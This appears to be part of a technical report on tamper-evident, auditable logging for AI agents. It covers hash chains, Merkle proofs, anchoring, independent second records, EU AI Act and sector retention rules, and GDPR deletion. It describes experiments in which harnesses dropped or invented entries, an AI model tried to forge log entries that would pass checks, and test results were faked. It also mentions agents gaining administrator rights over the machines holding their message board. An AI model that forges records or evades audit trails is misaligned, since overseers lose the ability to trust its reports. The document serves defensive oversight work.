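      h12       h34             h56       h78
     ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐           ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
    h1   h2   h3   h4         h5   h6   h7   h8
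```

Suppose entry 6 records B's deletion of customer 88213, and the investigator has a copy of the root from a reliable source. The log's operator hands over entry 6 and three hashes: `h5`, `h78` and `h1234`. The investigator then takes four steps:

1. Hash entry 6 to get `h6`.
2. Hash `h5` and `h6` together to get `h56`.
3. Hash `h56` and `h78` together to get `h5678`.
4. Hash `h1234` and `h5678` together, and compare the result with the root.

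If the two match, entry 6 was in the log with exactly this content when the operator computed the root. This is an inclusion proof. The investigator never sees the other seven entries, which helps when a vendor's log also contains other customers' data. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2^20 entries, slightly over a million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

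A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version. Suppose the operator published `h1234` as the root when the log had four entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The operator supplies `h5678`, and the investigator hashes the two together. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes can take more hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's example, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof contains five hashes. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing moved elsewhere, far more than the clean-up job needed.

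### Witnesses and anchors

A root is useful as evidence only if someone other than the log's operator has a copy. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator is completely untrustworthy and rely on auditors who collect its signed roots and demand proofs. They argue that even a mathematically sound log isn't tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will check an entry.

The operator could also keep two logs, showing an investigator one in which B deleted the customer records and a vendor one in which C did. Each log would pass every check on its own, and the investigator and vendor would discover the difference only by comparing roots. An outside witness can do this for them by storing each root it receives and accepting a new one only with a consistency proof from the previous one.

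Certificate Transparency (IETF RFC 9162) applies this idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, recording them in Merkle trees that anyone can audit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) builds on the same idea for agents, and warns that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. A company can't publish its agents' actions as openly as certificates, but it can publish the Merkle roots of its logs, which reveal almost nothing about the entries.

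Anchoring means publishing a root where the operator can't change it, such as with a witness, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain). Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines could also record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that an attacker would have to alter several logs at once.

Even emailing the root to an outside auditor once a day would help. If the company had done so at midnight on 3 March, any change made to the deletion entries between 4 and 12 March would have been detectable. An administrator could still have rewritten them undetected in the ten hours before midnight, and only more frequent anchors would shorten that window.

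### What the agent-specific designs add

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these techniques. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree for every batch of 100, links each batch's root to the one before, and anchors the result on a public blockchain. In a test on an artificial log of 10,000 events, its developers tried four attacks at ten positions each:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
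|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected them because the recorder had stored that entry's hash when it completed the batch. The attacks evidently did not recompute the other hashes, since doing so would have defeated the plain chain at every position. The 100% detection rate for Merkle trees without anchoring is therefore weak evidence that they would expose a dishonest administrator, who could recompute the hashes.

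*Agent Flight Recorder* reports that logging each event takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Shah and Kathrotia give the same figures for "hash-chained action logs", but they cite that paper, so theirs is not a second measurement. These figures include the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes that an unprotected log took, so the protection added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. On 38 events from real coding-agent runs, it added about 14 microseconds. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepared and signed an anchor at the end of each batch, but it could do this in the background. At 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, logging all 824 gateway entries for the deleted customers would take about 0.04 seconds and 0.4 megabytes.

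For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the paper projects that anchoring would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event a second, batches of that size would leave up to 100 seconds of events unprotected at any time. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. The clean-up job produced entries much faster and would have filled a batch of 100 about every 22 seconds.

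Shah and Kathrotia also chain their records, and took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds per record, depending on its type. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, chains every decision and lets the operator anchor the latest hash. AEGIS, the firewall that Nian and colleagues use as evidence, signs its chained records, which puts them at the highest of the paper's four integrity levels. However, a company with the signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again, and the scale has no level for an outside copy of the root.

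The designs depend on different assumptions:

| Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | At least one of these: the anchored roots remain available, the verifier's keys and any outside watchers are intact, or another machine has a copy of the log from before the break-in |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records | The agent can't modify the harness or the log, and the operator is honest |
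| *aiAuthZ* | Someone has an outside copy of the latest hash, if an administrator may have rewritten the log |
| AEGIS | Nobody who wants to alter the log can use the signing key |

### Entries that nobody wrote

*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly leaves completeness out of its goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is nothing to chain or anchor.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger signatures can't reveal actions left out of a log. For the clean-up job, the proof compares two possible histories. In the first, B makes 380 deletions, all approved, and its harness logs them. In the second, B makes the same 380 deletions plus another 32 without approval, and the harness leaves those 32 out. The log is identical in both histories, including every hash and signature. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which history happened, and so can't confirm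 that every deletion had approval. Disproving that claim is easier, because one genuine deletion with no recorded approval is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

Zhao illustrates the gap with a hypothetical agent. Its signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two logs shows the discrepancy, but the investigator needs another record to find out who sent the fourth email.

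Sequence numbers can reveal some losses without a second log. *aiAuthZ* numbers every row and reports a gap in the numbers separately from a broken hash. But if the gateway numbers entries as it writes them, a call it never recorded gets no number and leaves no gap. It is better for B's harness to number its own calls and for the gateway to log those numbers. A log with calls 136 and 138 but not 137 would then show that a call is missing. The harness should also report a final count, since losing the last few calls leaves no gap either. Numbering still wouldn't reveal calls B made by connecting to the database directly, because the harness wouldn't number them.

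Some omissions are bugs. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found one in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this fault and a similar one caused 19 records to omit tool calls, though all 19 looked complete.

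### Comparing two independent records

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a hash chain exposes omissions and false entries. They made a harness drop the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add a sentence that the model had never written in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading helped only a little. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of finished records that had been altered in one place and 10% of unaltered records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

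A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. It contains everything that passes between the harness and the model, every process started, and every file changed. A program compares the two records. An entry found only in the outside record was omitted from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record was invented or changed.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by mistake |
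|---|---|---|
| Harness made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after more exceptions to the rules |
| New runs with another company's model | 64 of 66 | None of 84 |

The last row is the best evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before those runs began. In 15 of the 84 records, the comparison also found calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results don't show how well the comparison would work on a job of several days.

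The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded. A one-line change then limited each item in the outside record to matching one item in the harness's record, and the next 50 attempts failed.

A harness can also give the model false results. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failed software tests to passed ones before the results reached either the model or the record, so the outside copy of the model's traffic contained the same false results. The record of processes exposed all 11 cases because it included each test program's exit code, which reports success or failure. A kernel recorder is therefore useful as an independent source.

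The experiment's operator could have altered the outside record too, but not the model provider's copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from one set of runs, and all matched byte for byte. In a dispute over the deleted customers, the provider's copies could show what B's model had requested, if the provider still had them.

The service that receives an action is another source of records. A nightly comparison of the gateway's log with the database log can reveal both missing and false entries, because every gateway entry for a successful deletion should have a matching database line. The comparison can check only details that both logs contain. If the gateway had written B's identifier for C's calls, the database log couldn't reveal the mistake, because it contains only the shared account. The two transcripts could reveal it, because the requests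 would appear only in C's.

The records also have to come from different writers. If one harness wrote B's transcript, trace and audit entry, all three could contain the same mistake. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

### Write-once storage and access control

Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't stop someone from deleting a log. Preventing deletion requires storage that physically or technically prevents changes. Their 1998 examples were recordable CDs and paper printouts; today a company can use a cloud storage folder that locks each file for a set period. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash chain in write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits and recommends a blockchain only for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party.

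Write-once storage protects an entry only after the entry arrives, and it protects false entries as well as true ones. The company also has to make sure that none of its administrators can turn off the write-once protection.

| Technique | Changed later | Deleted | Never written | False from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain without an outside copy | Detected, unless someone recomputes the chain | The same, except at the end of the log | No | No |
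| Evolving keys | Detected for entries from before the break-in | The same | No | No |
| Merkle tree with outside witnesses | Detected once a witness has the root | The same | No | No |
| Sequence numbers from the caller | No | Detected, except at the end without a final count | Detected if the call had a number | No |
| Second record by an independent writer | Detected if both records have the field | Detected | Detected if the action passed the second writer | Detected if the second writer recorded the truth |
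| Write-once storage | Prevented after arrival | Prevented after arrival | No | No |
| Access control | Prevented for people without the rights | The same | No | No |

Some companies may consider access control sufficient. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists it among the common protections for audit logs, and the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, includes protection against unauthorised changes and deletions. If the gateway writes to a server that no agent can reach, and only two administrators can change the log, the investigator mostly needs to worry about those two. A hash chain on the same server would hardly restrain them, because they could recompute it. Access control is also simpler to run than a system of keys and witnesses.

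Relying on access control to protect the log is reasonable for a company that only wants to find out which sub-agent made a mistake. It is weaker if an agent may have broken into other systems, because access control can fail in the same attack that the log is supposed to document. The agents in the OpenAI incident, for example, gained administrator rights over the machines that held their message board. Access control also gives outsiders little to check, so a customer who suspects the company of changing the log would have to trust the company's own administrators.

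The company can address that suspicion with little extra work by keeping its access controls and sending a root to an outside party every hour. On 12 March, the investigator could compare the gateway's log with the root sent at 15:00 on 3 March, less than an hour after the last deletion.

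## How long must the records be kept, and what may they contain?

A root held by an outside party is useless if the company has deleted the log. The company has to keep the log until someone has noticed the damage and the investigation has ended. Noticing the damage took nine days in the example and twelve weeks in the Australian case. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping logs, but European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and agents' logs often contain a lot of it.

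### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The clean-up agent would probably not be high-risk, since it only tidies a company's own customer list, but an identically built agent would be high-risk if it screened job applicants.

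Three provisions of the Act deal with logs. *Article 12* and *Article 26* are from the European Commission's online edition, and *Article 19* is from a copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | None |
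| Article 19 | The provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

The logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can change this period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules already require.

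The words "under its control" determine who must keep which logs. If the company built a screening agent for its own use and ran it on its own machines, it would be both provider and deployer, so it could not let the platform destroy the only logs along with the containers or delete them after 30 days. If it used a vendor's hosted agent instead, the vendor would have to keep the logs stored on its servers, and the company would have to keep those that reached its own systems. The operator of an outside tool server would probably have no duty under either article, because it neither provides nor deploys the high-risk system.

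None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

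A system already on the market before the rules for it take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027 and have no logging duty under the Act for years. The exemption doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, which is an important question for agents.

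### Does an entry have to identify the instance?

Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring by the deployer. It has no general list of fields that the logs must contain.

Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. A "use" is the closest thing in Article 12 to an agent instance. But the list doesn't include which running copy of the software was used, so entries from two copies running at the same time could be indistinguishable.

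A regulator could argue that the Act implies such a requirement. It demands traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a deployer who runs a thousand copies under one account can hardly monitor them if their log entries look the same. Similarly, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems share work, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

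CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard on logging, supports a narrower reading. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log with only the agent's name, version and actions could be enough for that. For example, if version 2.3.0 of the clean-up agent deleted customers who were not duplicates, it went beyond its purpose, whichever copy was responsible.

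The narrower reading fits the text better, so a company probably can't rely on compliance with Article 12 to give it an instance identifier. It has to add one for its own reasons.

However, the same draft could lengthen the retention period. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs have to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months would be too short for harm that emerges slowly, such as unfair rejections that applicants discover only after a year.

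### The state of ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is still in preparation. The cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) gives the voting period for the first full draft as 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the text had just reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, still listed it as under development.

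Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European draft refers to it and connects it to the Act. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the target for making the Act's standards available. But the catalogue entry for the logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, only six months before the first duties begin.

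The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would help an investigator tell A, B and C apart only if the developers chose identifiers unique to each instance. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists timestamps, error details, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers among the contents of a log. The harness could use `run_B_7Qm2` as the component identifier, or the name of a program that A, B and C all share. The draft prescribes no format, though an annex offers a sample data structure.

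The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, user requests, suspected attacks and changes in a model's performance over time. No heading refers to starting an agent or delegating work. One heading covers monitoring faults in the logging component itself, which could help a company notice that the component has stopped recording.

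### Rules that apply through the sector

Agents also come under older rules that cover certain kinds of record, whatever produced them. Four US examples show how much the periods vary:

- *SEC Rule 17a-4* (17 CFR 240.17a-4) applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or themselves.
- *The HIPAA Security Rule* (45 CFR Part 164, Subpart C) protects electronic health information.
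- *PCI DSS* is a standard from the payment card industry. Its requirement 10 deals with audit logs, and companies usually accept it by contract.
- *Memorandum M-21-31*, which the White House budget office issued in August 2021, set logging requirements for federal agencies.

| Rule | Records | Period | Closest field to an instance identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications and order records; ledgers | At least three years; six for ledgers | The individual who changed a record, under one of the permitted storage methods |
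| HIPAA Security Rule | Security policies, and actions the rule says to document | Six years | A unique name or number for each user |
| PCI DSS | Audit logs of systems that handle card data | At least 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | User identification |
| M-21-31 | Agencies' system logs | 12 months in active storage, then 18 in cheaper storage | A session or transaction identifier |

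None of these rules clearly requires a separate identifier for each agent instance. The name `crm_agents` could fill a user field, although a strict auditor might object to a shared account.

The scope of the rules can also be uncertain. A broker-dealer must keep an email that a sub-agent sends to a client about a trade, just as if an employee had written it. It is less clear whether the orchestrator's instructions to that sub-agent count as internal business communications. HIPAA requires health organisations to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but it sets no separate retention period for those logs. Its six-year period applies to documentation, and the text does not say that agent logs must be kept that long.

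State rules can apply to agents in the same indirect way. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Those systems would include many agents that screen applicants. The EU's 2026 Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body may examine. The code doesn't affect what an agent has to log.

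### The case for deleting

By contrast, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases.

An agent's transcript is hard to justify keeping under these rules. B's context may contain the names and addresses of hundreds of customers who had nothing to do with the deletions. It may also include a salesperson's private remarks, or a password that a tool returned by mistake. If the harness stores the whole context at every step, the log fills with repeated copies of this data, often with weaker protection than the customer database has.

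Personal data is hard to erase from such a log. If customer 88213 asks the company to erase her data, the company can delete her row from the database in a second, but copies may remain in the transcripts of A, B and C, in a trace and in a backup. The company may not have a way to find them all.

Opponents of long retention can also argue that most agent runs cause no damage, so the company would store thousands of harmless conversations for the sake of one investigation. If a possible future need were reason enough, the company could keep any data forever, which the GDPR's storage limit is meant to prevent. The AI Act partly supports this view, because its six-month minimum is subject to data protection law.

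The company has good arguments for keeping the log. Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss and to be able to demonstrate compliance. The 412 customers have an interest in the company finding out who deleted their records, and the log may be the only way to do so.

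However, these replies justify keeping only what is necessary. Keeping a record for a year is easy to defend if it says that B deleted customer 88213 at 14:07:22, but much harder if it contains the full text of every prompt, especially when the agent did nothing unusual. OpenTelemetry made recording the text optional partly for this reason.

### Separate periods for metadata and content

A company can therefore divide its records and delete the sensitive parts sooner. The periods here are only examples:

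| Data | What it can establish | Possible period |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage records, and audit entries without arguments | Which instance acted, when, and what started it | One year |
| Arguments, such as customer numbers | Which record the action affected | One year, encrypted |
| Prompts, replies and tool results | Why the instance acted | 120 days |
| All records of a job under investigation | Everything above | Until the case ends |

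With these settings, the investigator on 12 March could read A's faulty list. If someone noticed the missing customers only after five months, the company could still identify B but might never find A's mistake. To make this less likely, the company can keep content longer for jobs that delete records or make payments. If the system is high-risk, the company must also check whether the content is part of the logs that the Act requires it to keep for six months.

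The metadata may include personal data, such as the number of the employee who requested the clean-up, so it needs a deletion date too.

The last row of the table requires a legal hold, which is a way to suspend deletion. The investigator should apply it on the first day, before automatic deletion removes more evidence. Courts can also impose one. In May 2025, a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

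### Keys that a company can delete

If the company removes customer 88213 from an entry in a hash-chained log, the hashes no longer match, and the erasure looks like tampering. Write-once storage wouldn't allow the change at all.

Encryption with a deletable key avoids both difficulties:

1. The gateway creates a random key for customer 88213 and keeps it in a separate key store.
2. It encrypts the customer's details with that key and writes the encrypted text into the log entry.
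3. It computes the entry's hash from the encrypted text.
4. When the retention period ends, the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups.

The encrypted text stays in the log and the hash chain remains valid, but nobody can read the details any more. Step 3 matters because a hash of the original text would remain after step 4, and someone could test guesses against it.

This works best for short fields about one person. If a prompt contains the details of 50 customers and is encrypted with a single key, deleting that key to erase one customer's details also makes the text about the other 49 unreadable. The harness could encrypt each customer's details separately, but it would have to recognise them in free text, and it would miss some.

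Deletable keys also let a dishonest administrator destroy evidence while the log still appears intact. The company should require two people to approve each key deletion and record who approved it and why. Until the key is deleted, the encrypted details remain personal data, because the company can still read them.

### Why a hash may still be personal data

Hashing the customer number, which seems simpler than encrypting it, would still produce personal data. As with the hashed arguments in the audit log, anyone could recover the number by testing every possible one, and the GDPR covers information about anyone a company can identify with means it is reasonably likely to use.

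Keyed hashes are still personal data for the company, which has the key, but they might not be for an outside auditor who receives only the hashes. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.

Even destroying the key may not make the entry anonymous. The audit entry shows that B deleted a customer's record at 14:07:22, and the database log shows that the record deleted at that time belonged to customer 88213. Anyone with both logs can identify the customer by matching the times. To prevent this, the company also has to delete or alter the matching line in the database log.

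### What the default settings keep

Many companies simply accept their suppliers' default retention periods. The table compares Claude Code's transcript setting with the defaults in the other suppliers' 2025 documentation. Suppliers can change these settings, and contracts often alter them.

| Record | Default period | After nine days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts | 30 days | Available, if the disk survived | Deleted |
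| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for its API | Up to 30 days | Probably still held by OpenAI | Normally deleted |
| Google Cloud data access logs | 30 days, but off by default for most services | Available if someone had switched them on | Deleted |
| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | Available | Available for six more days |
| Azure activity log | 90 days | Available | Available for six more days |
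| Google Cloud admin activity logs | 400 days | Available | Available |

The last column corresponds to the Australian case. An agency that learned of an intrusion after 84 days would have less than a week to save a 90-day log, and the 30-day records would probably have been deleted. The 30-day records are often the ones that contain prompts or show who read which data.

Keeping a log for longer doesn't help if it omits the relevant events. CloudTrail's event history, Azure's activity log and Google's admin activity logs mainly record changes to cloud resources, such as creating a server or changing permissions. They might show that the platform removed B's container at 14:30, but they would not contain the 412 deletions inside the database. AWS can record more detailed events, but the customer has to configure that separately.

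Customers can't necessarily read the logs that model providers keep. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, for example, but customers can't search them as they would their own. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts at all. This protects confidential data, but it removes one of the few copies of B's conversation that could remain after the container is gone.

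According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone can retrieve the logs. A company can test this by choosing an action from five months ago and asking an employee to identify the agent instance behind it.

### How much space six months would take

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances day and night, each takes 200 actions an hour, and each action produces a 2-kilobyte entry:

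```
1,000 instances × 200 actions × 24 hours × 183 days = 878.4 million entries
878.4 million entries × 2 kB = about 1.8 TB
```

A single ordinary hard disk could hold that. At $0.50 per gibibyte, the price used earlier for Alibaba's traces, storing it would cost about $820. The size estimate is fairly generous. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged only 711 bytes, and at that size the total would be about 0.6 terabytes. Writing two entries for each action would double the original figure, and so would keeping a backup.

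| Period | Entries of 2 kB, one per action |
|---|---|
| 183 days | 1.8 TB |
| One year | 3.5 TB |
| Three years | 10.5 TB |
| Six years | 21 TB |

Content takes far more space. If the model processes 41,000 tokens before each action, and a token averages four bytes, the input alone is about 164 kilobytes per action. Over 183 days, that comes to 144 terabytes and costs about $67,000. Most of it is repetition, because each input contains nearly everything from the one before. If the harness stored only the new text, at perhaps 2,000 tokens per action, the total would fall to about 7 terabytes.
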